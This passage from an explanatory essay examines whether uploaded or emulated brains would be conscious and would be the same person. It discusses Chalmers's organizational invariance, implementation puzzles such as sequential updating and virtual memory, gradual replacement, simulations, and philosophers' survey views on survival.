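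Harnad also doubts that a computer could do everything a brain does, even judged by behaviour alone. A robot that acted like a person for a lifetime would need sensors and moving parts, which can't just be programs. Harnad thinks the brain's work is mostly sensorimotor "through and through", so there may be no purely computational core between the sensors and moving parts to upload. He accepts that this is an empirical question.

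### One processor for a whole brain

Even if experience is an organizational invariant, that principle covers an upload only if the upload shares the brain's organization. A brain's neurons all change at the same time, but a single processor updates simulated neurons one after another. Chalmers discussed a similar case, in which one demon does the work of every neuron, and concluded that the demon only helps the parts influence one another. It's less clear that the computer meets his definition of implementation.

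The small automaton with two entries, X and Y, shows what could go wrong. At each step X takes Y's old value, and Y becomes 1 if the old values differed and 0 if they matched, so [0, 1] should lead to [1, 1]. Suppose the processor updates X first and overwrites its old value, so that the memory holds [1, 1]. It then compares the new X with Y and sets Y to 0 because they match, which produces [1, 0] instead of [1, 1].

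Programmers avoid this by keeping all the old values until the new ones are ready. The program can write the new values into a second block of memory and copy them back at the end of each pass. Halfway through a pass, the memory as a whole doesn't match any single state of the automaton. Chalmers's definition allows this, because it requires only that each state reliably cause the right next state, and other events can happen in between. So we can apply the mapping once per pass, just as we looked at the pendulum once a second.

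The rules also hold only while the emulation program is in memory and the processor is working. Chalmers suggests treating a programmable computer as an automaton with adjustable parameters, which implements different automata at different settings. The emulation program is then one setting. A brain has its organization even though its neurons behave normally only while blood brings them oxygen. So the computer's dependence on its program doesn't by itself rule out its having the same organization, even if changing a single instruction might break all the rules at once.

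Updating neurons one at a time doesn't disqualify an upload under Chalmers's definition, but it would make the upload extremely slow. A processor that updated a billion neurons a second would need 100 seconds for one pass through 10¹¹ neurons. If each pass covered a millisecond of brain activity, one second of the upload's life would take about 28 hours. A practical emulation would divide the work among many processors, which wouldn't disqualify it either.

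### When a neuron's value moves

Virtual memory is a harder case. An operating system moves stored values to wherever there is room and keeps a pointer to each one, which gives its current location. Suppose two simulated neurons, A and B, each have the value 0 or 1:

| | Pointer for A | Pointer for B | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | slot 1 | slot 2 | 0 | 1 | empty | 0 | 1 |
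| After the move | slot 3 | slot 1 | 1 | empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neurons keep their values, but slot 1 first holds A's value and then B's. No slot belongs permanently to A, which breaks Chalmers's rule about separate regions. We could define A's region as every slot it might ever use, but then it would overlap with B's.

In his two-stage repair, the slots and pointers are the parts of a larger automaton, and a mathematical rule derives the brain's automaton from it. Here the rule is that A's value is whatever is in the slot its pointer points to. This second stage is attractive because it raises no new questions about what causes what. It also fits the common programming practice of running one program by means of another.

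But Chalmers requires only that the larger automaton bear an "appropriate relation" to the original, and he doesn't specify which relations are appropriate. If we allow any mathematical rule, the object with a clock and a dial again counts as implementing the automaton with X and Y. The repair therefore replaces the choice of a physical mapping with the choice of a mathematical one, which still needs a limit.

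Requiring that we can change each part without changing the others doesn't separate the two systems. In one, we can change A alone by writing to the slot its pointer gives. In the other, the object with a clock and a dial, we can change X alone. We may only have to turn the clock if Y is 1, but we have to turn the dial as well if Y is 0. In both systems, how we change one part depends on the state of the rest.

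A more promising limit would require the machine itself to use the rule. The processor follows A's pointer whenever it needs A's value, but nothing in the clock and dial works out X. This limit would allow virtual memory but exclude the false implementation. It would also exclude an encrypted brain whose bits share the same cells, because the computer never decodes them. Chalmers doesn't propose this limit, and anyone who did would have to explain why experience should depend on whether a machine decodes its own data.

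A company that ran uploads could avoid the problem by locking their data in place, which operating systems allow. Under the strict definition, an upload would qualify while its data was locked but might not otherwise. Chalmers could apply his replacement argument here. Turning off the lock wouldn't change anything the upload said or judged, so it would be strange if its experience disappeared. That's a good reason to loosen the definition, but it doesn't establish how much to loosen it.

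### Uploading a brain piece by piece

Chalmers describes three ways to make an upload. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, then repeats the process with other neurons. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact. It might use the same devices without replacing any neurons, or a scanner far more precise than any that existed when he wrote.

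Researchers have only begun to do this for animals. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on that map correctly predicted which neurons help a fly to taste sugar and extend its mouthparts. In 2025 another group mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Such maps leave out much of what determines how each neuron responds. A human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and as of late 2026 nobody has emulated one.

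Chalmers's case for uploading starts from a perfect upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input-output behaviour of each neuron and of anything else in the brain that matters. This assumes that a computer can calculate what those parts do. He then imagines replacing the parts gradually, and reuses the fading qualia argument to conclude that experience would most plausibly remain throughout. He also extends that argument's case against a sudden loss of experience. If experience vanished when we replaced one component, we could replace that component in ten smaller steps and ask whether experience vanished at one of them. If we kept dividing, experience would either fade over several steps or vanish when we replaced a single neuron or something even smaller. He finds such a sudden loss extremely unlikely.

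This version of the fading qualia argument has an advantage over the one with chips because, if it works at all, it also covers an emulation run by a central program. The replaced neurons can be simulated on a computer outside the head, connected to the remaining brain by radio. Once the computer has taken over two neighbouring neurons, they affect each other only through the central program, yet the person goes on making the same judgments. Chalmers therefore doesn't need to settle whether such a program is part of the brain's organization. The argument still depends on trusting people's judgments about their own experience.

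Chalmers also predicts that partial uploads would convince most people that uploads are conscious. If your sister had a tenth of her brain replaced and behaved as she always had, you wouldn't seriously believe that she had lost part of her experience. He compares the suspicion that such people are zombies to the suspicion that people of another ethnicity or gender are. The prediction is probably right, but the comparison isn't quite fair. People of every ethnicity and gender have the same kind of brain, while part of your sister's would be artificial, and whether that affects consciousness is the question in dispute.

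### Brains in simulations and simulated brains

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes two kinds of inhabitant that a simulated world can have. A biosim is a biological brain connected to the simulated world, while a pure sim is part of the simulation, brain included. Because a biosim has an ordinary brain that gets its signals from a computer, biological theories and integrated information theory (IIT) give no more reason to deny experience to a biosim than to someone playing a video game. These theories conflict with Chalmers's view only over pure sims.

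The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a computer could give a biosim every human experience, citing hot showers and skateboard crashes. These may require the brain to warm up or be jolted, not just receive signals about heat and movement. Chalmers thinks an advanced simulator could probably deal with this in several ways. The problem doesn't arise for a pure sim, since the programmer can simulate a warm or jolted brain.

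Godfrey-Smith's main objection is to pure sims. He suggests that experience may depend on electrical oscillations in neurons, which involve ions moving across cell membranes. He says a computer could represent these oscillations but wouldn't have them. Chalmers replies that parts of the computer do affect one another in oscillating patterns, at least at a certain level of abstraction.

The strength of this reply depends on the level at which we look for the pattern. Suppose a neuron's voltage rises and falls 40 times a second. In an emulation, a stored number does the same in simulated time, but the computer stores that number as a row of bits, and none of its voltages need to follow the same curve. The pattern is therefore present in the number but not in the circuits. Chalmers accepts that the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness, which is the problem of grain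 again.

Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers also disagree about how exact a simulation must be. Godfrey-Smith asks how precisely it would have to match the timing of two neurons that fire together. Chalmers answers, as he did about continuous quantities, that the simulation need only be as precise as the brain's own noise allows. It has to match a way some human being might have been, but not any actual person. That's enough for a humanlike sim, but someone who wants to be uploaded presumably wants more than a mind some human being might have had.

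A simulation might also contain people at different levels of detail. In a discussion with Eric Schwitzgebel about simulations of a single city, Chalmers considers one that models a person's family and close friends in full, their friends in less detail, and everyone else as stock images and statistics. He uses the example to ask where people's memories would come from, but it is also a hard case for his law. The family would be conscious if the simulation reproduced the organization of human brains, which the stock images do not. Organizational invariance doesn't settle whether the people in between would be conscious, because it applies only to systems that have the same organization as something conscious.

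### Seven cases

The table below shows whether, under each approach, a system would have the experiences of the person it copies. An asterisk marks an answer that follows, or seems to follow, from the approach but that its supporters don't state for that case. A neuromorphic copy has a separate physical component for each neuron. A coarse behavioural copy talks and acts like the person but doesn't model their neurons.

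| Case | Chalmers | Kanai and Ma | IIT | Biological views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement, once complete | Yes | Yes, if the parts match at the right grain* | Depends on how the new parts are built* | No |
| Neuromorphic copy | Yes* | Yes, if the parts match at the right grain* | Possibly* | No* |
| Emulation on a standard computer | Yes | Open | No | No |
| Coarse behavioural copy | No verdict* | May fail | No, on a standard computer* | No* |
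| Lookup table | Doubtful | No, unless its parts respond as the brain's do | No, on a standard computer* | No* |
| Recording | No | No | No* | No* |
| Encrypted emulation | Yes, if each bit has its own region* | Open* | No, on a standard computer* | No* |

Kanai and Ma's "yes" assumes that consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic organization. Their "no" means that the system doesn't realize the brain's organization, though it might still have some experience of its own.

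Chalmers's bridging laws leave open whether a standard computer would count, because the answer depends on whether its hardware and software together realize the right states and respond correctly to interventions. The laws do rule out a static file containing a map of someone's brain, so a saved upload that nobody is running would have no experience, however complete the file.

IIT is the only approach in the table under which a computer's wiring matters more than the program it runs. Its "no" for standard computers is based on the study by Findlay and colleagues. Gradual replacement is harder to judge. If each new part is a simple component that influences its neighbours as the original neuron did, the whole might stay integrated. If each part is a small digital computer, or a radio link to a large one, the person's conscious region might shrink as more neurons were replaced.

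The biological column applies the strict rule that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith's suggestion could be less strict. If the oscillations matter and the ions don't, a neuromorphic copy with real electrical oscillations might qualify as conscious, but an emulation on a standard computer still wouldn't.

Someone who wanted to be uploaded but couldn't decide among these approaches would have a reason to prefer neuromorphic hardware. Under each approach, an upload on that hardware has at least as strong a claim to consciousness as one on a standard computer, and under IIT it may have a stronger one. For the same reason, anyone who wants to simulate a brain without creating a subject who could suffer has grounds to be cautious about using neuromorphic hardware.

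### Would it be the same person?

A bridging law could imply that your upload will be conscious without implying that it will be you. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organization, so by Chalmers's principle he has the same kind of experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though his twin was alive. Organization therefore doesn't determine which person someone is, and an upload with the right organization doesn't guarantee that the original person survives.

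He gives an argument for pessimism. Suppose that technicians upload Dave without destroying his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave:

1. DigiDave isn't Dave. BioDave is, and he keeps Dave's house and friends.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, he isn't Dave when the technicians destroy it.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave, and Dave dies.

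Whether Dave survives uploading depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, survival requires the same brain or organism, so Dave dies. On a psychological view, it requires the right continuity of memories and other mental states, which an upload could have. On a closest-continuer theory, step 2 is false, because Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. That is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave if not. Some people find this unacceptable because it makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on what happened to somebody else.

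Gradual replacement seems to support the view that people can survive uploading. If replacing one neuron with a chip doesn't end a person's life, and neither does replacing the next, it's hard to say at which neuron the person dies. Many people therefore think that they would survive gradual replacement but not a scan that destroyed their brain. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this preference. Both procedures can end with the same program on the same computer, so anyone who prefers the gradual one has to explain why the route matters. One possible answer is that survival requires a functioning person at every stage, as there is in gradual replacement.

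Chalmers has no settled view on whether a person would survive uploading. He leans towards the psychological theory of personal identity and is most inclined to be optimistic, but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. Kanai and Ma also separate the question of whether an upload is conscious from the question of whether it is the same person. They say that if two computers realize the same brain's organization, there are two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains don't make one person. Their theorem doesn't show that anyone survives being uploaded or copied.

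Philosophers in general are more pessimistic about survival than Chalmers. In 2020, 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). About 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, and 19% a biological view. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds a copy from new matter, about 35% called this survival, 40% called it death, and the rest gave some other answer.

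The survey also asked about uploading, which PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes as "brain replaced by digital emulation". About 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. Not everyone answered this question, so the comparison with the teletransporter is rough, but it suggests that some philosophers would accept a copy made of new matter but not one made of software. The answers don't show how many respondents reject Chalmers's law, because someone who chose "death" may think that the upload wouldn't be conscious, or that it would be conscious but a different person.
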